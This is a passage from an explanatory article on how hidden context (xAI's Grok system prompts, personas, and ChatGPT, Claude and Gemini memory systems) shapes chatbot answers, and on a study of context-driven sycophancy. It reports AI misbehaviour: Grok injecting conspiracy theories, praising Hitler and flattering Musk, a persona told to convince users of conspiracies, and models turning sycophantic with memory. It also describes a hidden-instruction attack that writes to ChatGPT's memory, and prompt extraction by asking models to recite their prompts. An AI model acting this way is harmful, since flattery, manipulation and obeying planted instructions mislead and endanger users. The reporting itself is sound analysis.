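This edit restricted which sources the model could use. While the line was in place, a user who asked about misinformation on X could have received a calm answer with good citations and no sign that xAI had ruled out a whole class of sources. Users discovered the line only because they could see Grok's prompt. Babuschkin cited this openness as proof of transparency, although the prompt also contained an instruction never to display the prompt. He said that instruction was meant to keep the prompt from appearing in replies by accident.

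In April, The Decoder repeated the misinformation question from the February episode, and neither Grok 2 nor Grok 3 would name Musk or Trump, even after rephrasing and follow-up questions. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The article suggests that xAI may have trained the model further or adjusted the probabilities of its outputs. Different search results might also explain some of the change. When someone asked for transparency about controls other than the prompt, Babuschkin replied "Good point". A prompt that shows no sign of steering is therefore weak evidence that the company hasn't steered its model.

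### May: "white genocide" in answers about baseball

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The bot then began to bring up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers in South Africa, in reply to questions on other subjects. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples in which users had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, what a baseball player earned, what had happened in a wrestling match and about a picture of a dog. When people complained, Grok apologised, then immediately brought up South Africa again.

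Readers could guess fairly easily that hidden context was responsible, even before xAI commented, because the replies started suddenly, reached many unconnected users and had nothing to do with the questions. CNBC reporters could also reproduce them. If the same edit had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, most readers would probably have attributed the slant to Grok's training, or not noticed it.

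Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies went on for several hours. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI then blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company did not quote the added text or name the person who added it. The version that circulated came from Grok itself, so it has the same weaknesses as any prompt that a model recites.

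xAI promised three changes, which IT-Online lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't get around the review of prompt changes, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. The prompts went online that week.

Another odd reply may have had the same cause. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust and suggested that someone might have manipulated it for political reasons. The Decoder points out that Grok had reportedly received an instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives", and may have applied it to a subject its writer never had in mind. This is plausible, but the evidence for that instruction is again Grok's own recitation of it. By 21 May, Grok was relying on mainstream academic sources for both subjects.

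### July: sixteen hours of old instructions

xAI made two changes in early July, and only one of them was public.

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI edited Grok's published prompt. Czopek (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that a new instruction told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Grok was also told to assume that media viewpoints were biased. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users were linking Grok's shift to the right to these lines.

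The other change had gone live about nine hours before that article, at around 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated software that helps prepare the bot's input. Old code that should no longer have been in use then added a block of old instructions to the context. By the next afternoon, the bot had posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI switched the bot off on X at 3:13 p.m., about sixteen hours after the update.

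The company apologised that weekend and posted a long explanation, which a Dutch page, *groks instructies*, reproduces. The explanation lists eleven old instructions. Several harmless ones required Grok to reply in the language of the post, leave out links and make clear when it was guessing. Others described Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for speaking one's mind regardless of who objects, and extremely sceptical of mainstream authority and media.

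### How xAI picked out three lines

To find the cause, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". Presumably its engineers reran the bot on the same posts and threads with some of the instructions removed. xAI ended up blaming three of the eleven lines. Willison (2025) quotes them in full, and they amount to this:

- Grok speaks bluntly and doesn't mind offending "politically correct" people.
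- Grok should pick up a post's tone, context and language, and answer in kind.
- Grok should write as a person would and "keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already contains.

xAI's explanation is clearest about the second line, which told Grok to reflect the tone of earlier posts in the thread. Those posts are part of the bot's context when someone summons it. According to xAI, the instruction led Grok to prioritize agreeing with them over answering responsibly or refusing, so it wrote hateful replies in hateful threads.

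According to xAI, the demand for engaging replies led Grok to set aside its "core values" in some cases to hold the user's interest, which could mean offering an unethical or controversial opinion. xAI doesn't separately explain how the line about political correctness affected Grok. Presumably it removed a reason to hold back, since Grok could now treat causing offence as part of its job. The company adds that the lines made Grok reinforce any leaning that users had already drawn out of it in the same thread. This effect could easily grow with each turn, because each of Grok's replies becomes part of the thread it receives next.

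Musk's shorter explanation on 9 July, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", fits the line on tone best. It fits less well with Engadget's report that Grok made some of the Nazi references without prompting from users. In those cases, the other two lines or associations learned in training must have had more influence.

xAI's ablations are good evidence of a kind that outsiders seldom get, but the company published only the conclusion. It didn't release the test posts, the number of runs, or how often bad replies appeared with and without each line. The design of the tests matters too. Suppose that either of two lines is enough to cause the behaviour. Removing one of them changes nothing, because the other is still there, so a test that removes one line at a time would wrongly clear both. If the behaviour needs both lines together, removing either one stops it, and each looks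 like the whole cause. Eleven instructions make 55 pairs and 2,048 possible combinations, and xAI didn't explain which of them it had tried.

It also didn't report whether it had tested the public line about politically incorrect claims. That line was probably not enough by itself, since it was already in force before the update on the night of 7 July, but it may have strengthened the effect of the old instructions.

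Anyone who checked xAI's published prompts on GitHub on 8 July would have been misled. They would have found the "politically incorrect" line and reasonably blamed it, but xAI's own tests singled out three other lines. Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of these, about offending people, did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. He doesn't mention checking the other two.

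Unlike the gaps in Anthropic's archive, this one was apparently an accident. xAI said it didn't know at first that its software was adding the old instructions. A company can publish its prompt in good faith and still be wrong about what the model receives, because other code assembles the final input.

### Was it the prompt or the model?

xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model" and stated that the problem had affected no other service built on its models. If so, people were getting ordinary answers from the same model elsewhere while the bot on X was praising Hitler. This matters a great deal for attribution. The screenshots from 8 July were real, but they didn't show how the model replies by default, and someone who used them to predict its behaviour in another product would probably have been wrong.

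The other services lacked the old instructions, but most also lacked threads full of extremist posts for Grok to imitate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. xAI also had a commercial reason to blame something other than the model, since it launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after it switched the bot off.

More importantly, the model itself must have mattered. None of the eleven instructions mentions Hitler, Jews or Nazism. In May, by xAI's account, the added text directed Grok towards a particular response, so the prompt supplied much of the content. The July instructions were mostly about manner, such as being blunt, matching the tone and keeping people interested, so the content had to come from the threads and from what the model had learned in training. Training also determined how easily a request to be engaging could override the model's other values.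 A different model might have followed the same instructions by writing rude, chatty replies that didn't come close to praising Hitler.

So the old instructions explain why the replies began that night. The model's training helps explain why such general instructions were enough to produce them. Measuring how much the model contributed would require running several companies' models with the same instructions and threads. xAI reported no such comparison.

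A screenshot of a single reply from 8 July could also leave out the posts higher up in the thread, which Grok was imitating.

### What the New York Times found when it reran the old prompts

xAI kept changing the prompt after the scandal. On 11 July it told Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On 15 July it brought back an earlier version that allowed politically incorrect answers.

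In September 2025, the New York Times published a test of how these edits had affected Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the test in some detail. The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through the API. The API let them insert the system prompts xAI had used on different dates and compare the answers. They examined thousands of answers, which helps because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

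One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". In June, Musk objected when the bot on X told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. He accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. With the 6 July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

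By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. FlowingData quotes the other half of the result, which is easy to miss: the answers to about a third of the questions had moved to the *left*. Most of these were about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Out of 41 questions, that means at least 21 moved right and roughly 14 moved left, so very few stayed where they were. (The Decoder writes that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which is a different claim, because an answer can lean left without having moved.)

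The third of answers that moved left suggests that a system prompt doesn't always shift a model's answers in the intended direction. xAI's instructions told Grok to distrust the media and think independently, but didn't tell it what to think about abortion. Grok had to infer what the instructions implied for each question, and apparently it sometimes inferred a position further to the left. The Times took this as evidence of limits on Musk's ability to change Grok this way. That seems right for short, general instructions. A prompt that dictated an answer on each issue would probably have had a more predictable effect.

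The reporters also tested a business version called "Unprompted Grok", which runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is the strongest evidence that the prompt caused much of the slant. Someone who posted Grok's July answers as proof of the politics it had learned in training would have overstated the effect of training.

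The Decoder goes further and calls the slant a deliberate editorial choice. The test can't establish a motive, but Musk's posts give some evidence of one. When Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation", Musk promised to "fix that by morning". WUSF (2025), a public radio station in Florida, reports that Grok's answer to the same question then became "low fertility rates". Musk often raises low birth rates as a concern.

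Even so, the Times was testing a reconstruction of Grok. On X, the bot receives the thread around a question and can search for recent posts. The Times sent bare survey questions through the API, without the thread or the search, so its test could measure the effect of the prompt but couldn't reproduce everything a user on X would have seen. The test was also poorly suited to detecting failures like the one on 8 July, which depended heavily on the surrounding posts.

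The "unprompted" version of Grok that the Times tested may still have had some instructions from xAI. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI's repository included "injected prefix prompts" for models served through the API, and xAI may already have been adding them when the Times ran its test. They could have been short and politically neutral, but a comparison with a truly empty prompt would have to exclude them.

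xAI launched Grok 4 between the prompts of 6 and 11 July, so anyone rerunning the prompts also has to choose which model to use. Using one model for every run would isolate the effect of the prompt, but some of the old prompts would be paired with a model that users didn't have at the time. Switching models would match history better, but the change of model could account for some of the shift.

The earliest prompt mentioned in the accounts of the test dates from 16 May, the day xAI announced that it would publish its prompts. That suggests the reporters relied on the repository. If so, they could test only the prompts xAI had chosen to put there. The test also counted how many answers moved left or right, not how far they moved, so a change from strong to mild support for a tax counted the same as a complete reversal.

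Academic researchers have also used the published prompts. In *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing models for ideological bias, researchers rewrote the Grok 4 prompt from GitHub to favour a conservative Christian worldview. They wanted to test whether their auditing method, developed on short artificial prompts, also worked on a long real one. The results suggest that it did, although the researchers tested only one such edit. If the method works more widely, outsiders could use it to detect unannounced changes in Grok's slant.

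### Later changes, and what became of the repository

xAI made another correction in mid-July, after users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. It added a line requiring independent analysis, which Willison (2025) found in the GitHub history. This time the public record worked as xAI had promised. But the company also wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder (2025) reports, so it evidently didn't expect the prompt to solve the problem alone.

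Other prompts became public by accident. Grok has personas that users can choose, including a romantic anime character called Ani, a doctor and a therapist. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was revealing the instructions behind them. One persona had explicit instructions to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as the idea that a secret global cabal controls the world. A screenshot of a conversation with that persona would look like alarming evidence about Grok unless the person who posted it mentioned that the persona was turned on.

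In November 2025, the bot on X began to flatter Musk. It rated him fitter overall than the basketball player LeBron James and funnier than Jerry Seinfeld, sometimes in answers to questions that had nothing to do with him. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated the bot with loaded questions. Some users certainly tried to once the joke had spread, but that doesn't explain very well why the bot praised him in answers to unrelated questions. The flattery also appeared within days of the release of Grok 4.1, so the new model, a changed prompt and manipulation by users are all possible causes. Nobody outside xAI can tell which of them were responsible without ablations like those the company reported in July.

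The repository might have helped with later cases, but xAI let it go out of date. In July 2025, Willison had urged the company to make it update automatically whenever a new prompt went live, because the manual process was inadequate. The company's GitHub page, where it now calls itself SpaceXAI, lists the repository's last update as 18 November 2025, the day after the release of Grok 4.1. The same page lists updates to other SpaceXAI projects as late as 10 September 2026. Between those dates, the company released Grok 4.20, 4.3, 4.5 and 4.6.

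It's very unlikely that all of these models used the November 2025 prompts unchanged. A third-party collection, *System Prompts Leaks*, lists a prompt for "Grok 4.2" with several personalities, but readers who want a newer model's instructions must again judge whether a leak is accurate. By April 2026, xAI's repository had gone five months without an update, which may explain why Willison didn't count xAI among the labs that publish their prompts that month.

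Even a current repository would not show exactly what the model received. GitHub lists the prompt files as Jinja, a template format in which other software fills in blanks and decides which passages to include.

The company has since released that kind of code for a different product, its programming tool Grok Build. It published the source code in July 2026, after a controversy over the tool's uploads of users' code. Willison (2026) found the main system prompt in the code, along with a second one for the helper agents that the tool can start. The second prompt, now public on GitHub, includes an instruction not to reveal its contents. The company uploaded the code all at once, without earlier versions, so readers can't use it to see how the prompts had changed. The release also doesn't cover the bot on X.

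## How do custom instructions and memory get into a reply?

The Grok incidents came from text that xAI sent with every user's messages. Custom instructions and memory differ between users, so the model can receive different context when two people ask the same app the same question on the same day.

### Custom instructions and personalities

Custom instructions are simpler than memory because the same text goes into every chat. OpenAI doesn't offer them on the API and tells developers to use a system message "for a similar effect", so custom instructions evidently work much like a short system prompt that the user writes.

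ChatGPT also puts its own text around what the user enters. *ChatGPT's Personal Memory Affects Everything In Responses* (Yesilyurt, 2025) quotes an example from the data behind a ChatGPT page. The quoted text says that the user's profile comes with every conversation and so "is not relevant to 99% of requests". It instructs the model to silently judge how closely each request relates to the profile, and to acknowledge the profile only when the request is directly related to it. This is a single report on a marketing blog, and the profile contained only a preferred name. But the text came from the page's data, so it doesn't have the weaknesses of a prompt that a model recites. If this wording is typical, readers can't conclude that a user had no profile just because a reply doesn't mention one.

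Yesilyurt asked for the latest AI news, and the reply ended by offering news about SEO (search engine optimisation), finance, cybersecurity or climate. SEO had come up in Yesilyurt's earlier chats, so Yesilyurt credits the offer to memory. That may be right, but Yesilyurt had never asked about climate, so at least part of the list came from somewhere else. The other evidence in the post is a stored summary of the reply on the screen, which Yesilyurt mistakes for a summary of previous chats.

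ChatGPT users can also choose a personality from a menu: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. OpenAI doesn't explain how the choice reaches the model. The obvious method is a fixed passage of instructions for each personality, which is how Grok's personas worked. According to OpenAI, a personality affects how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules.

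In OpenAI's examples, the substance also changes a little. Asked whether someone could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the Default personality answers "Technically… maybe", while Candid answers "not really". In another example, a user who has waited an hour for a reply to a text message asks whether they are overthinking it. Friendly and Candid both say they probably are, Efficient says there isn't enough data to conclude anything, and Default offers comfort without quite answering. These are single samples, and a model's answers vary between runs, so the personalities may not account for all of the difference. Still, someone who saw a screenshot of the Cynical reply about the raccoon, which includes a remark about wasting "several months of your life", could easily take it as evidence that ChatGPT has become contemptuous of its users.

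OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes further controls that turn warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists up or down. Someone who complains that ChatGPT sounds too enthusiastic may have turned the enthusiasm up months earlier.

A saved memory that the user likes serious answers can also tone down the Quirky personality. If the user asks for an email or code, ChatGPT should ignore the personality and fit the style to the task. Changing the personality affects existing chats as well as new ones, so one conversation can contain replies in two styles, and nothing on the page marks the switch.

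### ChatGPT's saved notes

OpenAI has built ChatGPT's memory in three different ways. It began testing the first in February 2024, and within a day Willison had extracted the instructions behind it (*9 posts tagged “llm-memory”*). The system prompt described a tool called "bio". When something seemed worth keeping, the model sent that tool a short message, which the app stored. In later chats, the app put the stored messages in a part of the prompt called the "model set context", where the model could read them before it answered.

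OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a user who mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish. When the user asks for help with a birthday card in a later chat, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. Someone who saw only the later chat would think ChatGPT had suggested the jellyfish without being told about the toddler's interest.

OpenAI confirmed from the start that ChatGPT could save details with or without being asked. The company didn't announce the tool's name or wording, but researchers later found the "bio" tool and the phrase "model set context updated" in users' data exports. Willison's extraction was therefore accurate on those points.

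This design was the easiest to inspect because the settings listed every note. Users could delete notes one at a time, but deleting a chat did not delete the notes ChatGPT had made from it. From September 2024, ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice when it saved something, although two researchers who later tested the notice found that it didn't always appear.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed that a stranger could hide instructions in a web page or document that made ChatGPT save a note to its memory without the user's consent.

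### The profile of April 2025

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations. Paying subscribers got the feature first, and in June free users got a lighter version that gave only short-term continuity between chats. OpenAI described the material drawn from past chats as "insights" but didn't explain what they looked like.

Much of the answer comes from *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. Rehberger asked OpenAI's o3 model to list the headings in its system prompt, then to print the text under each one, and checked the results on a second account. The table shows the sections about the user.

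| Section of the prompt | What it contained | Entries Rehberger saw |
|---|---|---|
| Model Set Context | the saved notes, with dates | not counted |
| Assistant Response Preferences | how the user seemed to like answers | 15 |
| Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights | subjects from as far back as 2023 | 8 |
| Helpful User Insights | name, city, job, publications | 14 |
| Recent Conversation Content | date, short title and the user's own messages | about 40 chats |
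| User Interaction Metadata | subscription, device, screen size, account age | 17 on the web, 12 in the Mac app |

Rehberger expected ChatGPT to search old chats when a question called for it, and tested this by asking three times about very specific subjects from about a year earlier. The replies gave no sign that the conversations had taken place. Three tests are a small sample, but the results fit the other evidence, which suggests that the app kept a profile, updated it separately from the chats, and inserted it whenever a new chat began.

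The section on recent chats left out ChatGPT's replies, as Shlok Khemani, another investigator, also found. This reassured Willison, who starts a new chat when a model goes wrong and had feared that its mistakes would carry over. The user's own messages did carry over, so a new chat about holiday plans would have included a week of the user's angry messages about their employer.

Rehberger's findings come from a model reciting its prompt, and some of the details were wrong. One overview mentioned "3 memory-wipe events" that had never happened. Rehberger thinks ChatGPT inferred them from chats about memory. ChatGPT also sometimes copied facts from other sections into the list of saved notes. The general structure is fairly reliable because it appeared on two accounts, but any single line could be wrong.

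OpenAI has since confirmed the central point. *Dreaming*, its 2026 announcement of the third design, describes the 2025 feature as the first version of "dreaming", a background process that draws memories from chat history. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the section names, the limit of about 40 chats or the omission of replies.

Users had no page where they could read this profile. They could switch the feature off or ask ChatGPT what it remembered, but to see the text itself they had to extract it as Rehberger did. Microsoft had earlier planned to let Bing users see and edit such profiles, but hid them after people objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", according to a remark by Mikhail Parakhin that Willison quotes.

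Rehberger also noted that one user might be unable to reproduce another's result because their histories with ChatGPT differed, and that the poster's profile might have strongly influenced an odd ChatGPT reply shared on social media.

### What memory did to Willison's chats

Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, describes discovering this himself. Soon after the April update, he gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog, Cleo, and asked it to dress her in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume, but it also added a large sign in the background that read "Half Moon Bay". Willison lives in Half Moon Bay, a town on the California coast, but hadn't mentioned it in the chat. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it matched the setting of the photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. He told it to remove the sign, and the next picture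 stayed closer to the original background.

Memory is the most likely source, because the profile Willison later recovered names the town. ChatGPT's explanation is weaker evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason that isn't the real one. The model might also have recognised the area from the gravel, plants and mural in the photo. Repeating the request with memory off would have helped to show which explanation was right. Someone who saw only the shared chat would probably have assumed that the model recognised the area and been impressed.

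Willison had the same problem in a more serious test, when he asked o3 to guess where an ambiguous photo of his neighbourhood was taken. He then realised that ChatGPT could have his location from earlier chats, and he had to start the experiment again. The first run couldn't show how well the model can locate a photo from the landscape, because the answer might already have been in its context. Most people who post such a test wouldn't think to check whether earlier chats had given the model the answer.

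Willison recovered his profile using a prompt circulating online that asked ChatGPT to print everything under four headings, word for word. Because the prompt supplied the headings, their appearance in the answer doesn't prove that they exist in the profile, but the contents are much better evidence. They repeatedly mentioned pelicans, and included his work with SQLite databases, his experiments with prickly pear syrup, and his interest in how AI's carbon footprint compares with that of other things, such as orchestras. He had once compared training a model with sending a symphony orchestra on tour.

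The metadata included his exact iPhone model and the share of his past conversations with each OpenAI model. It also listed 30 of his last 121 messages as having "good interaction quality" and 9 as having bad. One line listed him as active on "2 days in the last 1 day", so either the app counted oddly or the model copied the line incorrectly.

Reading the profile made Willison a little less worried that one silly conversation would affect all the others. It recorded that he sometimes asks for a Russian-accented walrus, but also that he still expects practical content when he does. His main objection remained that he tries to control exactly what a model receives, and the app was now adding pages of material he hadn't chosen. At the time, he could turn the feature off or exclude individual chats by archiving them. In August 2025, OpenAI added an option he had asked for, which confines memory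 to a single project.

### Dreaming since June 2026

OpenAI began to introduce the present design, Dreaming V3, on 4 June 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT’s Memory Works*. Saved notes and the first version of dreaming had worked side by side because OpenAI didn't consider that version good enough to replace the notes. Dreaming V3 can work without the notes.

A background process now combines information from many chats and revises it as time passes. If a user mentions an upcoming trip to Singapore in July, the memory should change afterwards from "You're going to Singapore" to "You went to Singapore". Saved notes did not update themselves. In OpenAI's example, a user who is back in California asks for a takeaway that is still open. With the outdated memory, ChatGPT recommends places in Singapore. With the updated one, it starts from the user's home near Portola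 Valley.

It is less clear when the information enters the context. OpenAI says that ChatGPT doesn't search a user's history for every response, only when doing so is likely to improve the answer. This suggests that the app adds at least some material only when needed, unlike the profile that Rehberger found at the start of each chat. OpenAI doesn't say whether the app still inserts a standing summary.

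Users can now read and correct a memory summary in the settings, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources the app doesn't show individually. A "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but doesn't delete the source. Users can see more than they could in 2025, but they no longer have the complete list they had in 2024. Some can switch back to the old saved notes.

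When memory is off, OpenAI still makes limited use of personal context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

In OpenAI's examples, the effect of memory is easy to see. In one reply about Singapore, ChatGPT steers the user away from crowded food halls because the user dislikes "cramped solo seating", which the user hadn't mentioned in the question. A reader of that chat would know that hidden context existed. But OpenAI chose these examples to advertise the feature. If memory only makes the tone gentler, or moves one option to the top of a list, the reply may contain no such clue. In the bakery chat, ChatGPT could have used the note about the user's past regrets without referring to them.

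### Claude, Gemini and Grok

Anthropic began with a very different design. In 2025 it let Claude search past chats. A company spokesperson said Claude would build no user profile and would search only when the user asked, according to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*. After a year of reverse-engineering ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and another assistant, Khemani reported in the talk *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System* (2026) that each Claude chat started blank. Willison confirmed part of this by asking Claude to list its tools, which included one that searched old conversations by subject and another that fetched recent ones.

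Passages from old chats therefore entered the context as tool output only when Claude called one of these tools. The call appeared on the screen, so the user could see when Claude had consulted past chats. Willison preferred this to ChatGPT's method for that reason.

Claude soon moved to a second memory design. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a memory summary reached Team plans on 11 September 2025, Max subscribers in October and free users in March 2026. The app summarised a user's chats every 24 hours and supplied the summary to each new chat outside a project. This was close to ChatGPT's 2025 profile, except that users could open and edit the summary.

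On 10 July 2026 Anthropic replaced the daily summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during a conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that users can read, edit or delete each entry in a list of topics, and that the list contains everything Claude remembers. That claim of completeness is a stronger promise than OpenAI makes about its summary. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, and it never saves some things, such as criminal history, even on request.

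The older search tools still appear on screen as tool calls. Anthropic mentions no similar sign that Claude has read a saved topic, so a user may have to open the settings to see what it could have drawn on. The original chat may no longer exist, because deleting a conversation doesn't remove the entries that came from it, as it did under the daily summary.

Some entries in Claude's memory may come from another assistant, such as ChatGPT. Anthropic offers a prompt that users can paste into the other assistant to get everything it remembers about them, which they can then give to Claude. If ChatGPT had misunderstood something about the user, the same mistake could end up in Claude's memory.

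Outsiders have documented less about Gemini and Grok. Gemini can use past chats, and its memory connects with Google's other services, so a reply might reflect something in the user's email or calendar. Two researchers who exported their own Gemini data found no separate field for memory. xAI describes an option to personalise Grok with data from X, but not whether the app inserts the data at the start of a chat or fetches it when a question requires it.

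### Who writes the memories?

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that users have "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember, but two studies of real saved memories found that users had rarely asked ChatGPT to save them.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, published in February 2026 by Abhisek Dash and colleagues, used ChatGPT exports donated by 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe. Of these people, 65 had saved notes, 2,050 in total. For each note, the researchers searched the user message just before it for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "add to memory". Only 84 notes, or 4%, followed a message with such a phrase. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked.

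*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), published in September, is a larger study. Its participants came from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and 766 of them had saved notes. The researchers searched for request phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. They found that 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates followed a request, and they counted the other 95.36% as automatic.

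The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both studies relied on keywords and share that method's weaknesses. "From now on, call me Sam" is plainly a request to remember something, but it contains none of the phrases that Dash and colleagues list. "Help me save money" contains one of them but has nothing to do with memory. Zaman and Hoque would probably have missed a request in Hausa, a major language in Nigeria. Missed requests lower the estimates and false matches raise them, and neither study measured how often these errors occurred.

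A third analysis shows how much the method matters. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, also examined notes from 766 people, apparently the same donors, and had GPT-5 label them. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had requested them. Garimella counted 12,112 notes where Zaman and Hoque counted 7,051 updates, probably because Zaman and Hoque grouped notes from the same conversation. Garimella calls the work a first pass that took a few hours and may contain mistakes. I would trust none of the three percentages to the decimal point, but

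 all three analyses found that explicit requests were rare.

Users may welcome some automatic notes, such as one that reminds ChatGPT they are vegetarian. But people often don't know what their notes contain. Someone who shares a surprising reply and sincerely says they never told ChatGPT to treat them in any special way may still have a note that made it do so.

Most of the notes are accurate. When Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each note with the user's messages, it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and 14% as reasonable inferences. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%. Some of those low ratings were unfair, because the information had come from an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see. In other cases, ChatGPT had assumed too much. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. The paper also reports that 84% of the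 notes are "directly grounded" in what users wrote, but that figure measures the average overlap in words, not the share of notes that are correct.

A note can also make something temporary look permanent. In an example from Zaman and Hoque, with details changed for privacy, a question about a current illness became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Months later, ChatGPT could mention that cough when answering a question about exercise. Garimella found that about 65% of notes held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working, although one note contained a student's database password.

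Both studies and Garimella's analysis cover only the saved notes, not the profile that OpenAI introduced in 2025 or the memories that dreaming now produces. Zaman and Hoque's participants were also able to export their own data, so they were probably more technically confident than most users. Repeating the work on the current system would be difficult because, as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell in September 2026, ChatGPT's export no longer contains the memory entries.

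## How much does personal context change what the model says?

The personal context of a reply consists of custom instructions, memory and the user's earlier messages. Researchers measure its effect by sending a model the same question with and without it. They mostly use the API, because the apps don't let outsiders control what memory adds. The effect is large for some models and close to zero for others, and it depends a good deal on what the context contains.

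### Two weeks of real conversations

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a real person's chat history makes models more sycophantic. The researchers built a chatbot on GPT-4.1 Mini, and 38 US college students used it for two weeks, asking whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. Each student had one continuous conversation, which averaged 90 queries and 34,416 tokens. The researchers then gave models new questions with and without this history.

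The study measured two kinds of sycophancy. *Agreement sycophancy* is mirroring a user's positive self-image too much, through overly agreeable or flattering replies. *Perspective sycophancy* is mirroring a user's viewpoint too much. A model can mirror a viewpoint without agreeing with the user, for example by explaining a tax policy to a conservative user the way a conservative would.

To measure agreement, the researchers took ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong every time. The researchers rewrote the stories so that any student could plausibly have sent them, and ended each with some version of "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o scored the replies and matched the majority of three human raters 81.5%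 of the time.

The table shows how often each model gave a sycophantic reply with no context, and how many percentage points that rate changed when the model received a student's full conversation or a memory profile (a summary of that conversation).

| Model | No context | Full conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
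| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini's rate rose from 30% to about 75%. The 45-point increase is an estimate for only the eight participants who were neither men nor liberals, because the regression has separate terms for gender and politics. Those terms weren't statistically significant, so the average increase for all 38 participants is probably similar.

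The summary in the memory profile had more effect than the whole conversation, possibly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply and the conversation didn't. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. They could have tested this by keeping the profile and removing the instruction. The difference is important for real apps because the wording that Yesilyurt found around a ChatGPT profile plays the profile down, which might well produce a smaller effect.

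The researchers also tried synthetic context, made from unrelated ChatGPT-generated exchanges about facts and writing tasks. Agreement sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The increases for GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini were close to those from students' real conversations, so part of what looks like a model adapting to a person may be the effect of a long context. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because the model produced gibberish with many of the long contexts and the researchers excluded 55% of the synthetic ones and 38% of the students' own.

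For perspective sycophancy, the students read pairs of short explanations of US policies, one written with their history and one without, and rated how closely each matched their politics on a four-point scale. This part covered only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. History alone made no significant difference, but ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when the model could guess a student's views very accurately from it than when it couldn't guess at all. GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students and Claude's for 45%.

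The students gave the two explanations different ratings in 48% of pairs. Some of those differences are probably ordinary variation between runs. The students never compared two explanations that were both written without history, which would have measured that variation.

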